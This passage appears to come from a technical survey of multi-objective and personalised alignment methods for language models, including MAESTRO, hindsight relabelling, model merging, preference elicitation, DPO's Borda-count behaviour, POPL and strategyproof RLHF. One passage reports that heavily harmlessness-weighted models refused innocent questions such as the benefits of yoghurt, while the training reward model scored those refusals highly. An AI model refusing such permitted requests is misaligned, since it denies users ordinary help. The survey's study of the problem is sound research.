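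To improve an estimate, the algorithm adds the reward it has just received to the estimated value of the best next action. An ordinary update considers only the estimates for the current weights. The envelope update also considers the network's estimates for other weights, and uses whichever is worth most to the current user. Suppose training at w = 0.5 has produced an estimate of (6, 6) for compact answers, but the network's estimates at w = 0.45 still rank one-liners, worth (0, 10), highest. For a user at w = 0.45, one-liners are worth 5.5 and compact answers 6, so the envelope update uses the estimate for compact answers straight away. With an ordinary update, the network would have to learn about compact answers again at w = 0.45.

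Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates lead to the right utility for every choice of weights. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, each round reduces the largest error by at least 10%. The proof doesn't cover a neural network's approximations. In practice, the best policy jumps as the weights change, which makes training difficult, so Yang and colleagues begin by fitting the score on each objective and gradually shift to fitting the weighted sum. They also reuse each recorded step with many different weights, since the rewards on each objective don't depend on the user's weights. In the video game Super Mario Bros., they report about twice the average utility of the ordinary update.

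### Training on the weights that the model serves worst

Lee and colleagues apply the sampling approach to LLaMA-2-7B, a small open language model from 2023. The prompt contains the weights and a description of each objective, and separate models, called reward models, score the finished answers. One pair of objectives they tested, helpfulness and humour, is close to detail and brevity. The prompt describes helpfulness as a thorough response with plenty of facts and humour as being brief and casual, and the humour reward model gives higher scores to short replies than to long explanations.

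They first show how much the distribution of training weights matters by comparing one concentrated on balanced weights, one concentrated on the extremes and a uniform one. The balanced distribution produced the best front of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. A builder who picked a distribution based on its results for one pair of objectives could therefore get a poor model for another pair.

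Maximising the average can also favour changes that make a small group worse off. Suppose 10% of users have weights that are hard to serve, and a change to the model lowers their scores by 1 point and raises everyone else's by 1 point. The average rises by 0.8, so training to maximise it favours the change. Lee and colleagues prove this for any group that makes up less than half of the distribution.

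Their method, MAESTRO, moves the distribution towards weights with low utility during training. In each round, the model answers eight prompts with weights from the current distribution. The algorithm ranks the scores within this batch so that an objective with large scores doesn't dominate. It then shifts the distribution towards weights where the weighted ranks are low, draws weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and trains the model on the answers.

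With two objectives, the distribution has only two parameters. It can have a single peak or concentrate at the extremes, but it can't concentrate on two separate groups of weights in between. If the model performed badly for users at both w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, the method would have to cover many other weights too.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four methods that use less compute than training a model for every weight. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. Bone Soups is similar, but trains each model on a mixture of objectives. Panacea builds the user's weights into the network and trains on a fixed distribution of them. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and learns from examples. The table gives results for BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful requests, averaged over five training runs. Average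 utility is the mean over 11 evenly spaced weights, and lowest utility is the utility at the worst of them.

| Method | Harmless and helpful: average utility | Harmless and helpful: lowest utility | Humorous and helpful: average utility | Humorous and helpful: lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
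| Rewards-in-Context | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

MAESTRO also took the least time, 8.95 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 18.5 to 20.4 hours for the others. However, Lee and colleagues had to rebuild Panacea because they had no runnable code, so the original may do better. MAESTRO's advantage also disappeared on a summarising task that rated summaries for quality and faithfulness to the text. Its hypervolume was about the same as that of Bone Soups, and its average utility was third best.

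A higher lowest utility is good evidence that the model serves the worst-off weight better than the other methods do. It doesn't show that the model reaches the front there, because some weights have low utility even under their best policy. A natural test is to compare it with a separate model trained for each weight. Lee and colleagues trained 11 of these, which took 101.94 hours, and report that MAESTRO matched or beat them. They plot the fronts but don't give a regret figure for each weight. If the shared model can beat a model trained for a particular weight, that separate model wasn't on the front. The result therefore supports the practical claim that one model can be as good as 11 with less than a tenth of the training time, but the distance to the true front remains unknown.

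The model responds to extreme weights. When Lee and colleagues asked it which animals one could hunt for fun, it listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice on laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. But removing the description of the objectives from the prompt reduced coverage, mainly at the extremes.

The training seems to teach the model to follow stated weights in general. When Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt, a model trained on one pair of objectives could cover most of the front for the other pair. Its answers spanned four to five times the range of the untrained base model's answers to the same prompts. But a weak base model may exaggerate this benefit. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt another method on LLaMA-2-7B, its front collapsed, although its inventors had reported a wide front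 with a larger model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends mainly on how easy the base model already is to steer, so their figures may be a poor guide to much stronger models.

### How training can lose part of its users

The distribution of training weights can also narrow by accident. Envelope Q-learning reuses old experience with newly drawn weights. Hindsight relabelling instead replaces the weights the system was asked to follow with weights that match what it did. Suppose the assistant is asked for w = 0.2 but writes a long answer that scores (8, 2). Relabelling records this as a good example for w = 0.8. This lets every answer be used for training, but if the assistant often writes long answers, nearly all its training examples end up close to w = 0.8.

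Bonin and colleagues tested hindsight relabelling with four learning algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly robot walking or swimming, which gave 36 combinations. Most had 16 training runs each, with and without relabelling. Relabelling reduced average utility in 19 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, and improved it in only one. The other 16 showed no clear difference.

To find out which users were losing, they measured "abandoned preference mass", the share of weights at which utility falls below 90% of what the system achieves without relabelling. It averaged 69% in the 19 harmed combinations. The measure doesn't account for how much each user loses. For example, compared with the full menu of A, B and C, offering only C abandons 67% of weights and offering only A abandons 54%, although C has the higher average utility.

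Ordinary training statistics would not have revealed the problem. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the system's prediction error was lower for the relabelled weights than for the requested ones. The system was learning accurately about the few trade-offs it kept seeing.

Bonin and colleagues repaired most of the damage by recording a blend of 75% of the requested weights and 25% of the achieved ones. In the example with a request for 0.2 and an achieved 0.8, the recorded weight becomes 0.35. The blend brought 16 of the 19 harmed combinations back to normal and cut the abandoned share from 69% to 6%, though it made one previously unaffected combination worse. In one of the harmed combinations, relabelling half of the recorded steps did no damage, but relabelling all of them did severe damage. A moderate number of examples with the requested weights may therefore be enough to protect users whom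 the system would otherwise fail to serve.

They also found that the usual formula for the achieved weights can drop an entire objective, because it turns negative scores into zero. On four tasks, one objective was energy use, which was always scored as negative, so relabelling never recorded an example for users who cared about saving energy. Correcting the formula removed the harm completely on one of these tasks. Bonin and colleagues made this correction before counting the 19 harmed combinations, so the flaw doesn't explain them. All of these results come from simulations with two or three objectives, and it is untested whether language models lose coverage in the same way.

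### Filling the gaps between trained models

A builder with several trained models can try to serve other trade-off weights without more training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) compares two ways to do this. One gives the user the model with the nearest weight. The other merges the two neighbouring models by averaging their adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a shared base model.

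They used Alpaca-7B, another small model from 2023, and trained it to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. One set had six models, at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness, and another had three, at 0, 0.5 and 1. They then trained models directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and measured how far each shortcut's scores were from those of the directly trained models. The averages below leave out 0.5 because the set of three already contains a model trained at that weight.

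| Average gap from direct training | Nearest of six | Nearest of three | Merged neighbours from six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.06 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| Harmfulness score | 2.32 | 2.79 | 1.18 |

Merging came closest to direct training overall, mainly because it matched the harmfulness scores much better. Tsoi and Dönmez couldn't detect a difference from direct training in five of ten comparisons for merging and two of ten for the nearest of six models. The largest errors were near the extremes, where merging missed the helpfulness score badly at 0.9 and choosing the nearest model did worst at 0.1.

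Part of this comes from the test's design. Every target lies halfway between two of the six weights, and the rule for ties picks the lower one. A user at 0.1 therefore gets the model for 0, which has no training on helpfulness. Nearest-model selection would look better for a user at 0.18, who would get the model for 0.2. Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging only at the halfway point.

The gaps also don't measure how much utility a user loses. They are absolute differences, so they count a merged model as wrong even when it is better than the directly trained one. Each model comes from a single training run, and a second run at the same weight might have produced different scores. Still, the method doesn't guarantee a good result, because averaging the parameters of A and B may not produce anything like C. Merging can be delicate. Lee and colleagues found that the Bone Soups front collapsed at one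 setting that its inventors had recommended.

### When one policy is enough for everyone

Some pairs of objectives don't need an adjustable model. If a new policy scored (10, 10), every user would want it, whatever their weights. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict whether two objectives conflict from two quick measurements: how often the objectives favour different answers in the training data, and whether the base model's answers that score well on one objective also score well on the other.

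They trained separate models at several weights for helpfulness combined with another objective, and checked whether both scores rose above those of the base model. For data with human ratings, the measurements worked fairly well:

| Second objective | How often the objectives disagree | Correlation of scores | Weights at which both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
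| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |

Helpfulness and brevity had by far the highest rate of disagreement and showed a clear trade-off, so the assistant's dilemma is realistic. Helpfulness and correctness rose together at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that one well-trained model can be both helpful and correct, and that offering users a choice between the two would be misleading.

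This conclusion goes a little further than the test supports. Suppose the base model scores (4, 4), and training at two different weights produces models that score (10, 5) and (5, 10). Both models beat the base model on both objectives, but users with different weights still want different models. To show that one model is enough, the builder has to compare the trained models with each other and find that no user loses much if everyone gets the same one.

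Lee and colleagues saw an extreme case of weak conflict when they replaced the scorer for summary quality in the summarising task. MAESTRO produced almost the same answers at every weight, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. MAESTRO's answers barely changed because there was hardly any trade-off to learn, not because training had failed.

### Scores that come from reward models

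For data rated by GPT-4, Tsoi and Dönmez wrongly predicted from their measurements that helpfulness would improve together with a second objective, which covered honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Every trained model got worse on the second objective at every weight. The models had started writing very long, repetitive answers, some close to 1,000 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a limit on repetition, the answers were less than half as long on average, and both scores rose. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from the way the models generated text. Because the same reward model scored both versions, the experiment can't show whether the shorter answers were really better or the reward model just gave repetition lower scores.

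Lee and colleagues found a clearer failure in a second set of requests, many of them innocent. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, the trained models refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yoghurt are. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but another reward model for harmlessness gave them low ones. The training scores place such a model close to the Pareto front for users who care most about harmlessness, even though few of those users would want it to refuse such questions.

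MAESTRO stayed ahead of the other methods when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models not used in training. Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, which suggests that it had overfitted to the reward models used in its training. Rescoring is a useful check for this, but the new scorers are also models, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Tsoi and Dönmez asked people whether the adjusted answers suited them better. Both also tested evenly spaced weights, so their averages describe an imaginary population in which every trade-off is equally common.

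The effect of a user's weights also depends on the reward models, because MAESTRO trains on their raw scores, whose units are arbitrary. If a new helpfulness scorer ranked every answer the same way but gave scores twice as large, a request for 50% helpfulness and 50% humour would have the same effect as 67% and 33% with the old scorer. A user who asks for an even balance may therefore get something far from what they would call balanced.

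## Learning a user's weights from choices

To give each user the right policy, the system has to learn weights that users rarely state. But most users can say which of two answers they prefer. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* recommends comparisons because people find them easier than numerical scores and answer them more consistently over time.

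Each comparison splits the range of possible weights in two. A user who prefers A to C has a w above 0.6, and one who prefers C to B has a w above 0.4, so at most two answers are needed to identify the best of A, B and C. If the assistant asks about A and C first and w is uniform, 40% of users choose A and need no second question, so the average is 1.6 questions. The assistant never learns w exactly but doesn't need to, because each policy is best for a range of weights.

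People also make mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of noisy choice, a person picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in utility. They choose correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 point and 98% of the time when it is 4 points, so mistakes are most common when they lose the user the least utility. For example, a user with w = 0.58 may well pick A over C, but then gets 5.8 points instead of 6. Under this model, the average loss from relying on one answer is d/(1 + eᵈ), which is never more than 0.28 points.

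### Questions for one user

With many objectives and policies, the system can't ask about every pair. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, give an algorithm for a system that knows how its actions affect the scores but not how the user weighs them. The user compares two policies and answers "indistinguishable" if their utilities differ by no more than a small amount, ε. The algorithm has four steps:

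1. Find the best policy for each single objective and ask the user to compare them. The winner becomes the benchmark.
2. Add policies until every achievable list of scores is some combination of theirs.
3. Estimate how much each of these policies is worth relative to the benchmark. A comparison shows only which policy is better, so the algorithm dilutes the better one with a policy that does nothing and scores zero, until the user can't tell the two apart.
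4. Solve the resulting equations for the weights and compute the best policy for them.

Suppose a user has w = 0.7 and ε is 0.1. A is worth 7 to this user and B is worth 3, so A becomes the benchmark. The system then asks the user to choose between B and a mixture that uses A half the time and otherwise gives no answer. The mixture is worth 3.5, so the user prefers it. With A at 25% the mixture is worth 1.75, and at 37.5% it is worth 2.63, so the user prefers B both times. At 43.75% it is worth 3.06, which the user can't distinguish from 3. B is therefore worth about 0.4375 times as much as A, so after five questions the system estimates w at about 0.696.

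For k objectives, the number of questions grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), so greater precision requires few extra questions. But the better of two bounds on the user's loss grows with k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3), so halving it requires a user who can detect differences one eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the cube root.

A user also has to understand the policies they are comparing. A full policy is too long to read, and a single example can mislead because one policy may alternate between good and bad results while another is always mediocre. In their second feedback model, Shao and colleagues therefore describe each policy by at most k + 1 examples, each with a percentage, so that the weighted average of the examples' scores exactly matches the policy's scores. A random sample of the same size would usually miss rare events such as car crashes.

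In one of their illustrations, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but a traveller with a flight to catch may well choose the subway. This is the ESR problem again. The algorithm assumes that users weigh average scores, so it could wrongly infer that this traveller cares little about travel time.

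*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) allows for mistakes by keeping a probability for every possible set of weights. If all values of w start out equally likely and a user prefers A to C, the Bradley–Terry model makes w = 0.7 about 2.7 times as likely as w = 0.5, but doesn't rule out 0.5, so later answers can correct an error. The system chooses questions whose answers should most narrow the range of likely weights, and between questions it trains a single policy for the current average weights.

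They tested this in a small simulated building with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A program answered the questions, always ranking lives saved first and using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 10 answers the policy reliably saved everyone, and after 25 it closely matched the program's preferences. Despite these strict priorities, a weighted sum was enough to find the right policy here. But the program made no mistakes, so the test is weak evidence of how many questions a person would need to answer.

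Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose using a user's reactions instead of explicit questions. The system starts with a sensible default, such as brief answers to spoken requests, and moves to a different policy on the Pareto front when the user's reactions suggest something is wrong. They report no experiments. Reactions are hard to interpret, since a user may frown at a long answer because of its length or because of a factual error. The system also learns only after the user has received an answer they didn't want.

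### Answers from unidentified people

Preference datasets for language models usually pool comparisons from many people without using information about who made each one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no amount of such data is enough to rank responses by their average utility.

Suppose 70% of users have w = 0.7 and 30% have w = 0.2. If nobody makes mistakes, 70% choose A over C. The split would be the same if the minority's w were 0.5. But A's average utility is 5.5 when the minority has w = 0.2 and 6.4 when it has w = 0.5, while C's is always 6. The builder should therefore choose C for the first population and A for the second, even though both populations split the same way between A and C.

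Pooling noisy choices also hides how strong users' preferences are, even though people with strong preferences answer more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users with w = 0.7 pick A over C 73% of the time and users with w = 0.2 do so 2% of the time, so the 70/30 population picks A 51.7% of the time. A population in which everyone has w = 0.607 would pick A just as often, and for that population A is slightly better than C. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous model of noisy choice, building on earlier proofs by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell and by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang.

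Standard training still produces a ranking from such data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, adjusts a language model directly to make it more likely to give the answers people preferred. It assumes that everyone shares one utility function. Shirali and colleagues show that when people's utility functions differ, DPO with enough data favours answers in order of their Borda count. This count, named after a voting rule, is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset.

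In one of their examples, three equal-sized groups rate short, medium and long summaries. The first group values them at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. In the table, people are assumed to make no mistakes and to split evenly when indifferent, and the alternative comes from the other two lengths.

| Summary | Average utility | Preferred to short | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Borda count |
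|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.33 | – | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| Medium | 1.00 | 67% | – | 67% | 67% |
| Long | 1.33 | 50% | 33% | – | 42% |

The medium summary has the highest count but the lowest average utility. Against a long summary, it gets the votes of two groups that each gain 1 point from it, and the count doesn't reflect the 3 points that the other group loses. With Bradley–Terry noise, the counts are much closer (50.3% for medium and 49.8% for the others), but the order is the same.

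The Borda count can also get the answer right. If w is uniformly distributed across the assistant's users, C wins 60% of its comparisons with A and B, while A and B each win 45% of theirs. The count therefore ranks C first, and C has the highest average utility. But the builder can't tell from the anonymous comparisons whether the count is right in a given case.

The count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two other answers. They also estimated utilities for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

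### Repeated answers and known scores

Linking just two answers from the same person provides information that anonymous data lacks. For example, the two noisy populations both pick A over C 51.7% of the time. If each person answers twice independently, 37% choose A both times in the population with weights of 0.7 and 0.2, but only 27% do in the population where everyone has w = 0.607. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much people differ and correct DPO accordingly. The correction is approximate, so it doesn't guarantee the right ranking.

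The groups' average utility difference can be recovered exactly if every group judges every pair. Suppose two groups have utility differences of a and b between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that both prefer the first answer, divided by the probability that both prefer the second, is e^(a+b). The unanimous votes therefore determine the sum of the differences, and hence the average. This method discards every split vote, which is 72% of the data when groups with w = 0.7 and w = 0.2 compare A with C. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any training objective of this direct kind that recovers the right policy must discard split votes.

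They tested the method on a language model with three simulated groups who wanted responses of different lengths. Agreement with the true average utility rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separately trained reward model. They kept drawing votes until the groups agreed, so these gains don't reflect how many votes the method discards. A builder who can identify the groups could instead use all the data by fitting a reward model to each group and averaging the models.

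Knowing each answer's score on each objective offers another way around the impossibility result, which allows each group to assign any utility to any answer. If the builder can measure detail and brevity, and users weigh them linearly, only the distribution of w is unknown. If users make no mistakes, the share who prefer A to C is the share with w above 0.6, and the share who prefer A to B is the share with w above 0.5. Answers with other scores give other thresholds, and with enough of them the builder can trace the whole distribution. Noise makes this harder, but the builder can now distinguish the two populations that looked identical on A and C, because 69% of one and 89% of the other would choose A over B.

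The builder can then calculate the mean weight, which is enough to choose one policy for everyone. But the builder still can't tell from anonymous answers which user has which w, and so can't personalise. The inferred weights will also be wrong if the scores are wrong, for example if the detail scorer rewards padding.

### Each preference as an objective

Even if the data doesn't identify anyone, a builder can try to recover a menu from the disagreements in it. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls anything that affects people's preferences but isn't visible to the system "hidden context". For example, whether a person is left-handed may determine which side they want a robot to hand them things on.

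Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) treats every recorded preference as a separate objective. A candidate, which can be a policy or a utility function, satisfies a preference if it ranks the two options as the person did. One candidate dominates another if it satisfies every preference the other does and at least one more. The aim is to keep a varied set of undominated candidates, so that each hidden group has one that suits it.

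To choose candidates, POPL uses lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing:

1. Put the recorded preferences in random order.
2. Take the first preference and remove every candidate that fails it. If all candidates fail, keep them all.
3. Continue with the next preference until one candidate is left or the preferences run out, and copy a survivor into the next pool.
4. Shuffle the preferences again and repeat until the new pool is full.
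5. Add small random changes to the new pool and start the next round.

Suppose the candidates are w = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the data contains four preferences: A over C, C over A, B over C and C over B. If "A over C" comes first, only 0.8 remains. If "B over C" comes first, only 0.3 remains. If "C over B" comes first, 0.5 and 0.8 remain, and the choice between them depends on which of "A over C" and "C over A" comes earlier. Across all orderings, 0.3 and 0.8 are each selected three-eighths of the time and 0.5 a quarter of the time. All three therefore tend to stay in the pool, whereas fitting one w to all the data would give a single value.

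Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues state a theorem that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal for the combined preferences. Under the usual definition of Pareto-optimal, this requires some overlap in what the groups judge. Suppose detail-lovers compare only A with C and prefer A, while brevity-lovers compare only B with C and prefer B. A utility function that ranks C last satisfies both preferences, so it dominates each group's true utility function, although nobody holds it. The problem disappears if both groups judge both pairs. It also disappears if the candidates are restricted to weighted sums of known scores, because satisfying both preferences would then require a w both above 0.6 and below 0.4. With noise, one careless answer can keep a candidate that no user wants.

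Lexicase selection also guarantees Pareto optimality only relative to the candidates it starts with. If the pool contains w = 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, every candidate fails the preference "A over C". That preference therefore removes none of them, and users with w above 0.6 get no suitable option. The random changes may eventually produce one, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues leave open the question of when the final set is Pareto-optimal among all possible candidates.

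In simulations with two hidden groups, POPL found suitable options for both, while the alternatives often served only one. In a small grid world, some annotators wanted the agent to use the top door and others the bottom one. POPL produced a policy for each group, but repeated runs of a standard method produced policies for only one. On simulated robot tasks where one group valued speed and the other valued gentle movement, POPL's best policies generally beat the alternatives for both groups.

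They also tested the method on human judgements of language-model answers, some based on helpfulness and some on harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They measured how accurately each method predicted the helpfulness judgements and how often it failed on jailbreaks, which are prompts that exploit the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to obtain harmful answers. Distributional preference learning, one of the comparison methods, predicts a range of scores for each answer. The cautious settings use a low estimate of an answer's score instead of the mean.

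| Method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (categorical) | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Distributional (categorical), cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL had the lowest jailbreak rate of the methods that used all the data without a cautious setting, but its accuracy was about 2 points lower than that of standard training. This test combined POPL's whole set into one score for each answer, so it is evidence that the set represents the harmlessness judgements well, but not that individual users would get the right item from it. To choose the right item, the system still needs some answers from each user. In the simplest simulation, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose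 each group's item with a sample 2% the size of the training data.

### Learning from other users

A new user shouldn't have to answer hundreds of questions if earlier users have shown what people tend to disagree about. Barreto and colleagues model each person's utility as a weighted sum of shared "reward features", which the system learns from comparisons labelled with anonymous rater IDs. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes few examples. The features have no names, unlike detail and brevity, so a user couldn't easily check or adjust their weights.

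Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. With a fixed number of raters, their bound on the error stays above zero however many answers each rater gives. Its main term depends on (V₁/n + V₂)/m, where m is the number of raters, n is the number of answers each gives, V₁ is the variation within a person's answers and V₂ is the variation between people. With 1,000 answers in total, 1,000 raters who answer once each give (V₁ + V₂)/1,000, while 100 raters who answer ten times each give (V₁ + 10V₂)/1,000.

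The bound, which measures how well a given model's performance on the training data predicts its performance on new users, is lowest with one answer per rater. But with only one answer per person, there are no answers from the same person to link, so the data is effectively anonymous and the impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues applies. It makes more sense to recruit many raters and ask each of them a few questions. In experiments with language models, the benefit of reward features grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed.

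Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, looks for the exact condition under which this kind of learning is efficient, because some studies find an advantage for personalised models while others find that models without personalisation do as well or better. The condition is that users' weights are diverse enough to cover every direction in the shared features that could change someone's best response. If they are, a simple method that always acts on its current estimate keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, total regret grows at least logarithmically over time for every learner in a broad class.

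Suppose every user has w = 0.5. Their choices reveal only the sum of an answer's detail and brevity, so the system could mistake (8, 4) for (4, 8). This mistake doesn't harm these users, because both answers are worth 6 to them. Kang's condition ignores such harmless errors, which may make it easier to meet than the word "diversity" suggests. But the main theorems cover a fixed set of users, and the same mistake would harm a newcomer with w = 0.9. Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats the next best by a minimum margin. For the assistant, a margin of half a point excludes users whose w is within 0.05 of the borders at 0.4 and 0.6.

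When human answers are scarce, the builder has to decide whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict each person's preferences from a profile, and a limited number of human answers to correct the predictions, which are less accurate for some people than for others. Their method prioritizes a question if the prediction is probably poor, if the person's preferences are badly represented so far, or if the person belongs to a group the application is meant to serve.

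The builder sets how much these priorities count. In one setting Ding and colleagues tested, someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.6 gets about four times the priority of someone at 0.9, all else equal. With human answers for 20% of the comparisons, this setting closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between training only on guesses and training only on correct answers. The people were synthetic profiles, so the result depends on how well those profiles imitate real disagreement. The accuracy score also treats all errors alike. For a user who clearly prefers A to C, a wrong guess about B and C lowers the score but doesn't change which policy is best.

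### When users gain by misreporting

The discussion so far assumes that users answer honestly, if not always accurately. A user whom the system serves individually has no reason to lie, provided the system delivers the best policy for the weights they state. A user with w = 0.7 who reports it truthfully gets A, the best policy on the menu for them, and a false report can only produce A again or something worse. But if an adjustable model responds too weakly and gives C to anyone who asks for 70% detail, this user does better by asking for 100%.

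A user can gain by exaggerating when the system averages people's weights and gives everyone the same policy. Suppose three users have w = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. If the first user claims w = 1, the average rises from 0.57 to 0.67 and the choice changes from C to A. The first user gains 1 point, and each of the others loses 1. Those two can restore C by each claiming 0.25, but then all three reports are false and the builder can't rely on them to learn the users' weights.

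*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that preference training has the same weakness. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by answering according to false preferences, whatever the others do. An existing method that maximises average utility and another that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller both fail this test. With the first method, a single labeller can, in the worst case, reduce average utility to almost nothing by feigning a strong preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

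Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in general, any strategyproof method with k labellers can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. Their proof treats each method as a voting rule. A strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can be terrible for everyone else.

The assistant avoids this result because, with the policies in the order B, C, A, each user has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. The builder can then use the median of the reported weights. In the group of three the median is 0.5, and it stays there when the first user claims w = 1. A user can move the median only by reporting a weight on the opposite side of it from their true weight, which pushes the choice away from what they want. But the median doesn't extend easily to more objectives.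 If three users each care only about a different one of three objectives, the median weight on every objective is zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median rule that handles many features. It estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even under unfavourable estimates. Labellers can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are uncertain, but this gain shrinks as each labeller answers more questions about a wide range of policies. With enough labellers and answers, the policy approaches the one with the highest average utility.

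The guarantee assumes that the system can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Labellers can still conflict under this assumption, because one may want more of a feature and another less. But if all users want more of both detail and brevity, the assumption would make (10, 10) available, and everyone would choose it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the assistant's problem, where more of one quality means less of the other.

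## Efficient across objectives, inefficient or unfair across people

A group that shares one policy can apply the Pareto test to the policies' scores on detail and brevity, or to the utility each person gets from them. Suppose two users have w = 0.45 and w = 0.55. Policy A gives them utilities of 4.5 and 5.5, B gives 5.5 and 4.5, U gives about 5.0 and 5.5, and C gives both users 6. All four policies are on the Pareto front for detail and brevity, but both users would be better off with C than with any of the others.

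C wins because the two users' trade-offs are so similar. Moving from A to C loses 4 points of detail and adds 6 points of brevity. Even the user with w = 0.55 gains 2.7 from the added brevity and loses only 2.2 from the reduced detail.

A policy is efficient over people if no other available policy is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. When everyone uses the same policy and judges it by a weighted sum of the objectives, and each objective matters to somebody, any policy that is efficient over people is also efficient over the objectives. If another policy were at least as good on every objective and better on one, it would be at least as good for everyone and better for anyone who values that objective. The reverse doesn't hold, because A is efficient over the objectives but not over people.

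The two tests always agree if, for each objective, the group includes someone who cares only about that objective, because those people's utilities are the scores themselves and everyone else's utility is a weighted average of the scores. Without such people, the tests may still agree for a particular menu. For example, users with w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 get (2, 8) from A, (8, 2) from B, (6, 6) from C and (3.9, 6.6) from U, so all four policies pass.

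With two objectives, only the most extreme members of the group affect the result, because the utility of anyone between them is a weighted average of theirs. A builder who serves one user and knows only a range for w can therefore treat the ends of the range as two people. If w is between 0.45 and 0.55, only C is left. If it is between 0.5 and 0.65, C eliminates B and U, and the builder must still choose between A and C. A single reliable answer that the user prefers C to A rules out both A and U.

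All of this assumes a shared policy. If the assistant can give B to the user with w = 0.2 and A to the user with w = 0.8, each gets 8, which is more than C gives either of them.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weight of each person

Efficiency over people eliminates some shared policies, but it rarely leaves just one. The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, describes what a group's ranking must look like if it respects unanimous preferences. It has three premises:

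1. Each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility.
2. The group's ranking, or that of whoever decides for the group, also follows expected utility.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the group does too.

The lotteries have known probabilities, so everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Under the theorem's assumptions, the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

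The reason is mostly geometric. We can plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the utilities it gives the members. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them, and by the second premise, a group that is indifferent between two lotteries values any mixture of them the same as either one. The group's lines of equal value are therefore straight and parallel, like those of a weighted sum. By the third premise, more utility for any member is an improvement, so the lines slope downward.

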